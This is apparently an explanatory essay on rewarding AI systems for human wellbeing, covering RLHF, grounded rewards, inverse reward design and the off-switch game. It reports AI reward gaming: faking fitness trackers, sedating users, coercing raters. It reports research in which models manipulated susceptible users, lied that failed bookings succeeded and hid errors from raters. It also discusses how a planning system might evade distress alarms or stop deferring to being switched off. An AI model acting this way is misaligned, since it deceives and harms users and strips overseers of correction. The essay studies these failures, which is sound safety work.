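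They suggest treating preferences as evidence of what people value, and training a system to meet the standards of its role. A general assistant would be trained to be what people would consider a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows exactly what its user wants. It leaves hard choices to the user, lets the user's values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. With the grieving man, it would probably answer his question honestly, offer to help him contact a friend, and let him decide the rest.

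Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether it improves their own lives. When a system affects many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have those people negotiate the standards it must follow. They expect this to be easier than agreeing on a single scale for ranking every outcome.

Geoffrey Irving, then an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, made a similar suggestion in an interview with Greenberg (2024), *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?*. He thought developers should try to avoid needing to know what human values are, and that building assistants partly achieves this. He accepted that developers would still need a general idea of people's values, for example to stop an assistant from helping a terrorist.

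This is probably a better aim for a chatbot than maximising its users' wellbeing. It requires less knowledge, and it limits how far the system will go on a user's behalf. But developers who train a system to be a good assistant still have to score its assistance, and a rater's opinion is only a proxy for how good that assistance is. Some of the standards are also as vague as wellbeing. Forbidding manipulation, for instance, requires deciding which ways of changing a person's mind are legitimate, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't obvious.

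### Doctors manage without a definition

A doctor can set a broken leg without a theory of wellbeing. Treatment reduces the patient's pain, which a hedonist would count as a benefit, and helps him walk again, which he wants to do and which will help him work and see his friends. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Accounts of well-being*, health economists often use quality-adjusted life years, a rough measure of how healthy someone is, as a stand-in for welfare. Governments fund parks and pensions using similarly rough ideas of welfare, and many people are better off as a result.

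Some AI researchers take the same approach. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to help people flourish, compares this aim to public health, which promotes good health as well as preventing disease. The paper does not adopt a single theory of wellbeing, on the grounds that the elements of wellbeing support each other. Virtues help people achieve worthwhile goals, and achieving them brings satisfaction and happiness.

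An imprecise definition of wellbeing seems good enough for a system with modest powers. A chatbot that suggests ways to sleep better doesn't need to know whether hedonism is true, because sleep is good for people under all the theories. Irving hopes developers can choose tasks with enough leeway for imprecise definitions to work.

The argument that theories of wellbeing agree in practice is much less convincing for a system that searches hard for the highest score. The theories agree that sleep is good for people and broken legs are bad because pleasure, fulfilled desires and friendship usually go together in ordinary lives. They disagree about the experience machine and Parfit's drug, which provide a great deal of one good without the others. As in extremal Goodhart, a system that tries to maximize happiness has a strong incentive to find such cases.

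Doctors also don't maximise any measure without limits. A hospital that tried only to maximise years of healthy life might lock up smokers and force them to exercise. Real hospitals don't, because patients can refuse treatment, courts can punish abuses, and doctors care about things the health measure leaves out. Governments that get wellbeing badly wrong may lose elections. Experience in medicine and public policy therefore supports using a vague goal under such limits, but is weak evidence about maximising one without them.

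A designer who can't decide between the theories could try to avoid anything that one of them ranks very low. In the grieving man's table, helping him return to his friends is the only option that no theory ranks last. The same rule would exclude the experience machine, which does badly on an objective list, and the drug, which the addict would reject for his life as a whole. This seems sensible for choosing among a few options that people have already thought about. It would be less reliable with a system that could invent millions more, since philosophers have found the known counterexamples one at a time. Even with a definition, the designer would still need a way to measure each kind of wellbeing in real people.

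## What happens when an AI is rewarded for measured wellbeing?

Developers could reward a system for measurements that usually go with a good life, such as sound sleep or a satisfied answer to a survey, without first settling what a good life is. David Silver, who led the team that built the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, propose something like this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They predict that AI systems will soon learn mainly from the results of their own actions, and much less from human writing and ratings.

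### Turning a goal into measurements

Silver and Sutton object that people usually rate an AI's actions before seeing the results. An expert who compares two cake recipes has to guess which cake will taste better, whereas someone who eats the cakes knows. A system that learns only from the expert's ratings can't discover a recipe that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton therefore want *grounded* rewards, which measure what happened after the system acted. These can include people's own reports of pain or tiredness, exam results, sales or carbon dioxide levels.

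No single measurement suits every goal, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that chooses and combines several. If a user asked the system to "improve my fitness", the network might turn this into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. For a user who wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. Users would also report how satisfied they are, and these reports would adjust the network. Silver and Sutton call this *bi-level optimisation*, because the system maximises the measurements while a second process looks for the mix that leaves the user most satisfied.

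Suppose a man's reward is w × steps + (1 − w) × sleep, with both scored out of 10. The system can recommend a hard walking programme, which scores 10 for steps and 4 for sleep, or a moderate one, which scores 7 and 8. If w starts at 0.8, the hard programme gets 8.8 and the moderate one 7.2, so the system recommends the hard one. The man becomes exhausted and says so. The network then lowers w, and once w is below 4/7, the moderate programme scores higher. A few complaints have changed months of advice without anyone having to write a formula for fitness in advance.

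On Google DeepMind's podcast in April 2025, the presenter Hannah Fry pointed out that the lowest possible resting heart rate is zero. Silver answered that people's feedback would correct such mistakes. He mentioned a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips covers the world with them. He said that if the system's overall goal were human wellbeing and it understood signs of distress and happiness, it would change course as soon as the paperclips began to upset people. He also said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

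Silver and Sutton compare the method to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games them. They accept that it offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that systems which pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to intervene. They also expect the real world to slow progress, since even a drug designed by AI needs time-consuming trials.

### Byrnes's objection

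Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, agrees that the most powerful future systems will probably learn this way. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that Silver and Sutton's reward would make such systems extremely dangerous.

He starts with the measurements. If the reward counts the steps on a fitness tracker, the system can take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. If it counts hours of sleep, the system can drug the user. In the example above, this adds a third plan:

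| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Reward if w = 0.8 | Reward if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard walking programme | 10 | 4 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| Moderate walking programme | 7 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| Tracker on a paint shaker, sedative at night | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The fake plan scores 10 for every value of w, and neither honest programme scores more than 10. The man would certainly complain about the sedative, but his complaints can only change how the two measurements are mixed, and no mix helps. Byrnes imagines a network that can combine 100 measurements in any proportions. If every combination leads to dangerous behaviour, he says, the network is choosing from "a 100-dimensional snake pit", and choosing more cleverly doesn't make any of the options safe.

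The argument depends on the premise that every combination is bad, which Byrnes supports with examples, not a proof. If the network could switch to a measure that is harder to fake, such as a fitness test in a clinic, the man's complaints would do some good. Byrnes would probably reply that this works only until the system can corrupt the test. In his Spanish example, the system bribes or threatens whoever runs the exam.

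Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that the user's satisfaction could also serve as the overall objective. The system could then raise its reward by forcing the user to give good feedback, or by changing the user to show more signs of happiness. Silver's remark about distress has the same problem. A system can reduce signs of distress by making fewer paperclips, but also by making people unable or afraid to show distress.

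A reader of Byrnes's post objected that a system early in its training would be too weak to coerce anyone, so its first attempts would earn bad feedback and it would learn not to try. Byrnes replied that a chess program learns early on that losing its queen is bad, but a good one later discovers positions where giving up the queen wins the game. He expects any system capable of running a company or doing original science to explore just as widely. His answer is convincing for a system that keeps learning and looking for better strategies, but less so for one that stops learning before release.

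#### What the objection assumes

Byrnes is describing systems that don't exist yet. Today, developers fix a bad reward by switching the system off, changing the reward and training again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for quite a while and to produce impressive, profitable systems. He thinks it will fail once a system can plan far enough ahead to prepare for its developers' reaction. Such a system might hide what it was doing or copy itself to another computer.

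Byrnes also assumes that the system would care about people only as a means to reward. Watching someone queue for ice cream teaches you how to get ice cream, but it doesn't by itself make you want to join the queue. Most people do feel some desire to join in, because they want to fit in and follow others' norms. Byrnes thinks this desire comes from a part of the human brain's reward function that nobody yet understands well enough to copy. A reward based on heart rate and sleep would not include that part.

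Byrnes concedes that today's language models pick up human habits, including kindness, because they learn most of what they can do by predicting human text. He counts a chatbot's apparent kindness as some real evidence that it isn't secretly indifferent to its users. But he adds that training with rewards is becoming more important in language models, and that he sees more ruthless behaviour as a result. In a later interview with Shapira, *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, he still predicted a shift to "ruthless sociopath AI".

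One remedy would be to reward only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. The system would then have less reason to take control of the user's life, but it would also lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton hope for. Byrnes, who works on the problem, thinks a safe reward function probably exists, since people can be both highly capable and kind, but he objects that Silver and Sutton haven't described one.

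Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered him. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked why people already feel threatened by AI systems that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes points out that Sutton's own paper reasons confidently about such systems, and that we can reason about their motives in the same way. Byrnes had asked for a reward function written out in enough detail for others to look for flaws, but neither Sutton nor Silver appears to have published one.

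Silver and Sutton are now both building companies around learning from experience. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* that Silver's company, which aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

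### What the measures of wellbeing miss

In a comment under his post, Byrnes describes a simple way to reward a system for making money. The owner waits until the money is in his bank account, checks how it got there, and then presses a reward button. Byrnes thinks this would work until the system could seize the button. Wellbeing is harder to reward this way, even with an honest system, because no record like a bank balance shows whether someone had a good year.

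Researchers most often measure wellbeing by asking people about it. Britain's statistics office asks people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, and many American surveys ask whether people are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. The answers are easy to collect, and people can decide for themselves how much each part of their lives counts. But the answers rank people without showing how much better off one person is than another.

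Suppose two chatbots each have 100 users, who answer the American question as follows:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if the answers count as 1, 2, 3 | Average if they count as 0, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 20 | 60 | 20 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| Chatbot B | 35 | 25 | 40 | 2.05 | 1.70 |

Chatbot B wins on the usual scoring, but chatbot A wins if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is twice as large as the next one. We can't tell from the answers which scoring is right.

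The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that this problem is general. Surveys sort people's happiness into a few categories, so comparing two groups' averages requires assumptions about how happiness varies within each category. Standard methods rank the groups reliably only if happiness is equally spread out in both, which is almost never exactly true. Bond and Lang examined nine well-known areas of happiness research and could reverse the standard results in each by stretching the scale in ways they considered plausible. Other economists, including Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik, reply that many such reversals would require people to use the scale very unevenly.

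Even if Kaiser and Vendrik are right about most research, a developer who uses the answers as a reward still has to choose a number for each answer. If the answers are scored 1, 2 and 3, training would favour chatbot B, which leaves more people unhappy. The spacing between the numbers matters even with a single user, because a chatbot's reward, like the self-driving car's, has to rank gambles correctly.

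#### Memory and the moment

People's memories are also an unreliable record of how they felt. In 1993, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues asked 32 students to hold a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and some more, yet 69 percent of the students chose it when they had to repeat one of the two. Kahneman explained this by the *peak-end rule*, under which people judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted.

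Under a rough version of the peak-end rule, people remember an experience as the average of its best moment and its last. A user who would rate the successive parts of a conversation 4, 4, 9, 4 and 8 out of 10 would remember it as an 8.5, although the ratings average only 5.8. They would remember a conversation rated 6 throughout as a 6, even though it was slightly better on average. A chatbot rewarded according to a survey at the end of each conversation could therefore learn to provide one very enjoyable moment and a warm goodbye.

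Researchers can avoid this by asking people how they feel several times a day. But these ratings leave out much of what people value when they look back. The widower would give his honest conversation about his wife's death terrible ratings while it lasted, even though it was what he most wanted for his life as a whole. Rewarding a system for momentary ratings also gives it an incentive to steer people away from anything difficult, such as studying.

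#### Time spent

Companies often rely on behaviour instead, particularly how much time people spend with a product. Companies can record this for every user without asking them any questions. Time spent would be a good measure of wellbeing if people stopped using things that made their lives worse.

Hunt Allcott and co-authors measured Facebook's effect on wellbeing in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They paid a randomly chosen group of users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family. Their reported wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement. Many still wanted a substantial payment to stay off Facebook for longer. So an hour a day on Facebook may have made people feel slightly worse, but a system rewarded for time spent would still have been rewarded for that hour.

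### Influencing the person who gives the reward

Byrnes's examples of coercion are hypothetical, but researchers have seen a language model learn to manipulate simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams and co-authors (2024) trained models on feedback from users played by other language models. The conversations covered emotional support, travel bookings, advice about risky habits, and politics.

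The models reliably learned to exploit the feedback. When a booking failed, a model would claim it had succeeded, because the user rated the conversation before finding out. In one conversation, a model encouraged a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through his working week.

Williams and co-authors then made only 2 percent of the users susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from what they wrote and to manipulate them, while behaving well with nearly everyone else. An example with invented numbers shows why training can lead to this. Suppose 50 percent of susceptible users approve of honest answers and 95 percent approve of manipulative ones, while 70 percent of other users approve of honest answers and 20 percent approve of manipulative ones.

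| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Be honest with everyone | 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 70% = 69.6% |
| Manipulate everyone | 0.02 × 95% + 0.98 × 20% = 21.5% |
| Manipulate only susceptible users | 0.02 × 95% + 0.98 × 70% = 70.5% |

The third policy has the highest reward, so training favours it if the model can tell the users apart. Yet it raises average approval by less than one percentage point, so a developer who watched the average would see a slightly better product. Reading conversations might not reveal the problem either, since a random sample of 50 would be expected to include only one with a susceptible user.

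Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed what the models had learned. Williams and co-authors also tried mixing in ordinary safety training and using another language model to veto bad answers. Both helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler forms of manipulation that got past the safeguards.

The simulated users were probably easier to read than real people because each had a written character. Real users may also recognise some manipulation and resent it. The experiment also relied on feedback that a model could easily exploit. Still, it supports part of Byrnes's argument without his strongest assumption, because these models didn't need long-range plans, only some users who approved of bad answers and a way to identify them.

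*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) analysed 1.5 million real users' conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might be distorting their beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a false belief or making a personal decision for someone. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. They may have been right about some of these conversations, and some users may have changed their minds later, but their ratings would still have been a poor reward.

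### Trials of chatbots and loneliness

A developer who wanted a better measure than approval might follow users for weeks and ask about their lives. Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did so in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and co-authors, 2025). For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT every day, exchanging more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as being unable to cut down.

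People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial. This doesn't show that the chatbot made them lonely. The researchers assigned the type of conversation at random, but people chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk longer. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

The evidence about conversation type is stronger because it comes from random assignment. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones left people slightly lonelier but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. A developer who used these measures as a reward would have to decide how much extra loneliness a given drop in dependence was worth. Voice also seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. A system that maximised use could therefore push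 people past the point where using it helped them.

Shorter studies can give more favourable results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and co-authors found that talking to a chatbot companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos online. Over a week of daily use, people felt less lonely after their conversations. Both studies can be right, because a conversation may comfort someone tonight even if a habit of such conversations leaves him with fewer friends next year. A reward based on the change in loneliness after each conversation would count the comfort but miss any later loss of friends.

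Slower measurements also make training harder. If someone has 300 conversations with a chatbot before filling in a wellbeing survey, a single score has to serve as the reward for all of them, although most had nothing to do with the result. The score will also depend on the person's job and health, and on the season. This gives developers a practical reason to prefer quick signals such as approval, even though a system can exploit them more easily.

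### Using distress as an alarm

A developer can also watch for signs of distress without training a model to reduce them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has tried this. OpenAI used language models to search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for ones in which the user's mood got worse. It then used the models to try to work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change. OpenAI used the users' mood only to decide which conversations to examine.

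Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Some of the failures would have been hard to find in a laboratory. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, but didn't make clear whether he meant individual cells or whole rows. ChatGPT's code deleted whole rows, and he lost all his data. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by offering to do the next step instead of doing it. Each reply was harmless, and only the user's growing annoyance revealed the problem.

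A doubled rate is useful for deciding where to look first, but it makes for a weak alarm. If users' moods worsen in a share p of conversations, and these are exactly twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, then the share of all violations that the alarm picks up is 2p/(1 + p). With p at 10 percent, this is 0.2/1.1, or about 18 percent. More than four-fifths of the violations would occur in conversations where nobody's mood got worse. (The 10 percent is invented, as OpenAI didn't publish the figure.)

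The alarm also depends on the mood of the user, who may not be the person at risk. Sheahan describes a user who wanted to make a girl cry and got increasingly harsh advice from ChatGPT. The system flagged the conversation because the user himself became anxious. In another case, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, which may have been part of a romance scam. Sheahan calls this a lucky catch, because the system flagged it only for mentioning distress and would probably have missed a scammer who sounded cheerful.

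#### The same signal as a reward

Other developers use people's reactions as a reward. *Synergy* (2026) describes an agent that learns from what users write after it has done a task. A second model reads the next few messages, scores the work as −1, 0 or 1 on each of several dimensions, and combines the scores into a weighted total. The score has less effect when the interpretation of a message is uncertain. Using later messages is sensible because users often don't discover problems right away. But an agent can also improve its score by making users sound pleased, whether or not the work was good.

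If low measured wellbeing sets off an alarm, someone investigates why the user was upset and fixes the cause. In the spreadsheet case, OpenAI could train the model to ask before it deletes anything. If OpenAI used the measurement as a reward instead, training would favour anything that kept the user calm, including asking first, but also apologising charmingly or hiding the loss.

The difference between monitoring users' moods and rewarding an AI for them depends on what developers do with the results. If a company makes 16 versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the fewest alarms about users' moods, it is selecting on those moods even though no version was rewarded for them. The pressure is mild, because choosing one version out of 16 conveys at most 4 bits of information, whereas reward training can use the signal in millions of conversations. But repeating the choice every month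 for a year could convey up to 48 bits. Over time, the chosen versions might upset fewer people without serving them better, much as breeders produced flat-faced dogs by choosing among puppies.

An alarm also needs to be independent of the reward. If developers already train a chatbot to win users' approval, it will tend to fail in ways that users like, as GPT-4o did when it flattered them, and an alarm based on users' mood will rarely go off. The susceptible users in the experiment by Williams and co-authors approved of the model's manipulation, so their mood would not have given a warning either. OpenAI's method is somewhat better than this suggests, because the models that read the conversations also found failures that users hadn't noticed. But those conversations had already been flagged because the user's mood was getting worse.

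For today's chatbots, using distress as an alarm therefore avoids much of the pressure that makes wellbeing measurements unreliable as a reward. Developers also need measurements that they don't use for training or for choosing which version to release. They could examine a random sample of conversations in which users seemed content, or survey users several months later and ask those users' friends how they are doing. These checks are slow and expensive, and a company that relied on them to choose between versions would gradually turn them into targets too.

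An alarm would probably only delay the problem with the long-range planners Byrnes has in mind. Sheahan reports that more capable models are better at finding failures in conversations, with GPT-5 ahead of the older o3 and o1, so the alarm may improve as chatbots do. But if developers respond to an alarm by switching a system off or retraining it, a system that plans ahead has a reason to prevent the alarm. It could do so by serving its users well, or by keeping them cheerful while it did something else, and the users would look equally cheerful either way.

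## Can the reward be learned from people instead of written by hand?

A passenger who has taken two trips in a self-driving car can usually say which one she preferred, even if she couldn't write a formula for a good trip. With enough judgements like hers, an algorithm can look for a reward function that fits them, so nobody has to list everything that matters. RLHF does this for language models, using pairs of answers instead of pairs of trips.

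### From choices to scores

Most of these methods rely on the formula behind reward models, P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), which researchers call the *Bradley-Terry model*. To learn a reward, the algorithm finds the scores r that make people's choices most likely. Suppose 80 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. The odds are 4 to 1, so the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln 4, or 1.39. If 60 of 100 prefer B to C, that gap is ln 1.5, or 0.41. Only gaps matter, so we can set C's score to 0, which puts B at 0.41 and A at 1.79. The model then predicts that about 86 percent of raters would choose A over C, although nobody has compared them. A reward model fits its scores in the same way, but computes them from the text of each answer.

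The formula assumes that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they usually choose the better option and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. But raters can easily miss an important difference and notice a trivial one. Suppose 95 of 100 raters prefer an answer without spelling mistakes to the same answer with them, but only 60 of 100 prefer an answer with the right dose of a medicine to the same answer with the wrong dose, because many miss the error. The formula gives correct spelling 2.94 points and the right dose 0.41. If the points add up, training will favour a well-spelt answer with the wrong dose over a badly spelt one with the right dose.

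The formula also assumes that all raters share the same preferences. If 80 raters always prefer A and 20 always prefer B, the gap is again 1.39, and the formula treats the 20 raters' choices as mistakes, even though A might be dangerous for them.

### When the model of the rater is wrong

Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who moved to Google DeepMind to lead its AI safety and alignment work, calls such a formula a *human model* because it connects what people do to what they want. In her talk *Optimized Misalignment*, she said the assumption that people are noisily rational can be useful but is "completely wrong". Her group also found in a mathematical analysis that even a tiny error in the wrong place in the human model can make the learned reward catastrophically wrong.

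The effect of accidental clicks depends on how far apart the two answers are. Suppose one answer is so much worse that raters would choose it only once in 1,000 comparisons. The true gap between the scores is then ln 999, or about 6.9. If raters also click the wrong button 1 percent of the time, they choose the worse answer in about 1.1 percent of comparisons, and the formula gives a gap of only 4.5. With that rate of wrong clicks, the inferred gap can't exceed about 4.6, however terrible the worse answer is. For a 60–40 choice, the same clicks would only change the gap from 0.41 to 0.40. The clicks therefore distort the scores of the worst outcomes most, and a self-driving car needs those scores to be accurate.

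A developer who knows about the clicks can make the human model more accurate by adding them to the formula, which recovers the gap of 6.9. Dragan's more hopeful result is that, under certain conditions, a more accurate human model guarantees a more accurate reward. The main condition is that people's choices are *log-concave* in the reward, which roughly means that one region of possible rewards fits the choices best, rather than several regions that are far apart. Dragan thinks real people probably don't meet this condition exactly but come close. She hopes that large AI models, which have learned a lot about human behaviour, will help build better human models, though she said her own attempts over many years had made little progress.

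#### Raters who see only part of the work

Careful raters can also mislead the algorithm if they don't see everything the system did. Suppose an agent has to convert 100 customer records to a new format, and the rater sees only the final screen. With invented numbers, it could do one of three things:

| What the agent does | Records converted | Records the rater thinks it converted |
|---|---|---|
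| Converts as many as it can and shows no details | 98 | 70 |
| Spends some of its time documenting each conversion | 90 | 90 |
| Converts fewer and hides the error messages | 80 | 100 |

The rater prefers the version that looks finished, so training teaches the agent to hide its errors. If 90 of 100 raters choose that version over the documented one, the formula assigns hiding errors a reward advantage of ln 9, or about 2.2 points. The raters judged honestly and sensibly from what they saw on their screens, but the human model wrongly assumes that they compared what happened.

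*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that when raters see only part of what happens, RLHF favours whatever looks best to them, and that this leads to at least one of two failures. In *deceptive inflation*, the system makes its work look better than it is, as the agent does when it hides the errors. In *overjustification*, the system gives up real results to make a good impression. For example, if the agent couldn't hide its errors, training would favour documenting every conversion, which would leave the customer with eight fewer records.

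How good a behaviour looks equals how good it is, plus whatever the rater overrates, minus whatever the rater underrates. So if the best-looking behaviour isn't the best one, the rater must have overrated it more, or underrated it less, than the best one.

A developer can sometimes correct for this by making the human model account for what the rater could see, as the same paper proposes. But if a finished job and a job with hidden errors look identical on screen, no number of comparisons will let the algorithm distinguish them, so someone has to look at the records.

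### Treating a written reward as evidence

A reward written by hand also contains information about what its designer wants, even if the reward is wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a system should treat the written reward as evidence about the goal, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice is building a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass lawns, so she rewards it for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. She never thinks about lava, so her reward doesn't penalize driving into it, and a robot that follows the reward literally will drive straight through any lava in its way.

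Inverse reward design assumes that Alice probably wrote a reward that works well in the situations she considered:

chance that she writes a given reward ∝ e^(β × V)

V measures how well the resulting behaviour would serve her real goal in those situations, and β measures how skilled she is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the goals she might have had from the reward she wrote.

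Suppose the dirt route on Alice's test map is two steps longer than a shortcut over three squares of grass. Each step subtracts 1 point. The robot considers two possible goals, one where each square of grass subtracts another 2 points and one where grass has no extra penalty. Alice can write a reward that leads to the dirt route or one that leads to the shortcut, and β is 1.

| Alice's real goal | Extra cost of dirt route | Extra cost of shortcut | Chance she writes the reward for the dirt route |
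|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid grass | 2 | 6 | 98% |
| Grass doesn't matter | 2 | 0 | 12% |

If both goals were equally likely at first, and Alice writes the reward that leads to the dirt route, the chance that she wants to avoid grass rises from 50 to 89 percent. But her reward can't help the robot distinguish between two goals that differ only in whether lava is harmless or disastrous. The test map has no lava, so every reward she could write produces equally good behaviour under both goals. If the chance that lava is disastrous was 50 percent before the robot read her reward, it is still 50 percent afterwards.

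The robot still needs a cautious way to act on this uncertainty. Suppose that crossing one square of lava saves four steps but has a 1 percent chance of losing 100 points. The expected loss is 1 point, so a robot that plans for the average outcome would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning, which gives extra weight to the possible goals under which a route would do badly.

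Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids and report that it did substantially better than following the written reward literally. In the harder tests, Alice's robot had no category for lava and had to detect that its sensor readings were unlike any from the test map, but it still avoided the lava. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about some squares, which one read as the target and the other as grass. The literal robot went to those squares, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors recognised.

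This is an elegant answer to the problem of the missing item, because the designer doesn't have to think of lava. But a robot that avoids everything new will also refuse to cross a safe footbridge. It could ask Alice instead, if she has time to answer. The robot also needs to know which situations she considered. That is easy with one test map but much harder with a language model, since nearly every conversation is new in some way and nobody can say which differences matter. The calculation also takes a lot of computing, because the robot has to work out how it would have behaved under every other reward Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to approximate it even on their grids.

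### A system that doesn't know the goal

A system that is uncertain about what people want could learn from everything they do, including switching it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained the general idea in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI system both try to achieve the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is.

This differs from copying people. A robot that played an assistance game well would work out that a man likes coffee in the morning and make it while he washes. If it copied his routine instead, it would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. Hadfield-Menell added that people behave differently when they know a robot is learning from them. The man might go out of his way to show it which cup he likes, so the robot can learn more from him than if he didn't know it was watching.

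#### The off-switch result

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study when a robot would let a person turn it off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The robot in the game tries to maximise its plan's value to the person, but is uncertain what that value is. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the plan or switches the robot off. Switching off has a value of 0.

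Suppose the robot estimates an 80 percent chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits and the person always decides correctly, she will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Leaving the switch alone therefore raises the expected value by 4, because the robot learns from her decision whether the plan is good.

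Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, the robot never loses by waiting for that decision, however confident it is. If the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, it gains by waiting.

People make mistakes, however. Suppose this person makes the wrong decision one time in ten, whichever kind of plan it is:

| Chance that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who is always right | Wait for a person who is wrong one time in ten |
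|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

The robot should still wait at 80 percent, but at 99 percent it does better by ignoring her, because she is then more likely to block a good plan than to stop a bad one. The better choice changes at about 95 percent.

Sometimes we would not want a person to be able to switch a machine off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car can determine fairly reliably what it should do and the toddler can't, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

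#### Why the incentive can fade

The worry is that a very capable system might come to see all people as too irrational to defer to, the way adults see toddlers. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which reworks the off-switch game to include what the robot and the person learn from each other's moves, repeats the point that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain about what people want and knows them to be irrational.

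A system that learns about people usually becomes more certain over time, so the incentive can disappear quickly. Suppose the robot starts out 80 percent sure that its plan is good, and then sees the person approve an earlier plan of exactly the same kind. She approves good plans nine times out of ten and bad ones one time in ten, so the odds go from 4 to 1 up to 36 to 1. After this single approval, the chance that the plan is good is 97 percent, and the robot would act without waiting.

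This is fine if the approval was sound. But suppose she had seen only a tidy final screen. If the robot's human model wrongly represented her as having seen everything, the robot would be just as confident. If she then tried to switch it off, it would treat the attempt as one of her mistakes. An error in the human model can therefore make the learned goal wrong and remove the robot's reason to accept correction when correction is most needed.

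Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that designers should give a system an appropriate level of uncertainty. In the example, the robot became confident too quickly because it treated 10 percent as the exact chance of a mistake and assumed that it understood what the approval meant. A better robot would consider that the person might have seen only part of the work, that her goals might have changed, or that its whole model of her might be wrong. One approval would then be much weaker evidence, and an attempt to switch the robot off would be stronger evidence that something had gone wrong.

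I think this reply is right in principle but hard to put into practice, because the designer has to anticipate how the human model could be wrong.

If she could list them all, she could probably have corrected the model already.

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are mainly a tool for analysis. He said that building current systems as solutions to such games would not, on its own, meaningfully reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, because available methods couldn't track the kinds of uncertainty that a truly advanced system would need to track. He thought the theory was mainly useful for identifying research worth doing, especially on estimating uncertainty about goals.

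### Limiting the damage of a wrong reward

RLHF usually discards this uncertainty because training treats the reward model's score as correct. Two methods from 2026 try to use the uncertainty.

#### Preparing for the worst plausible goal

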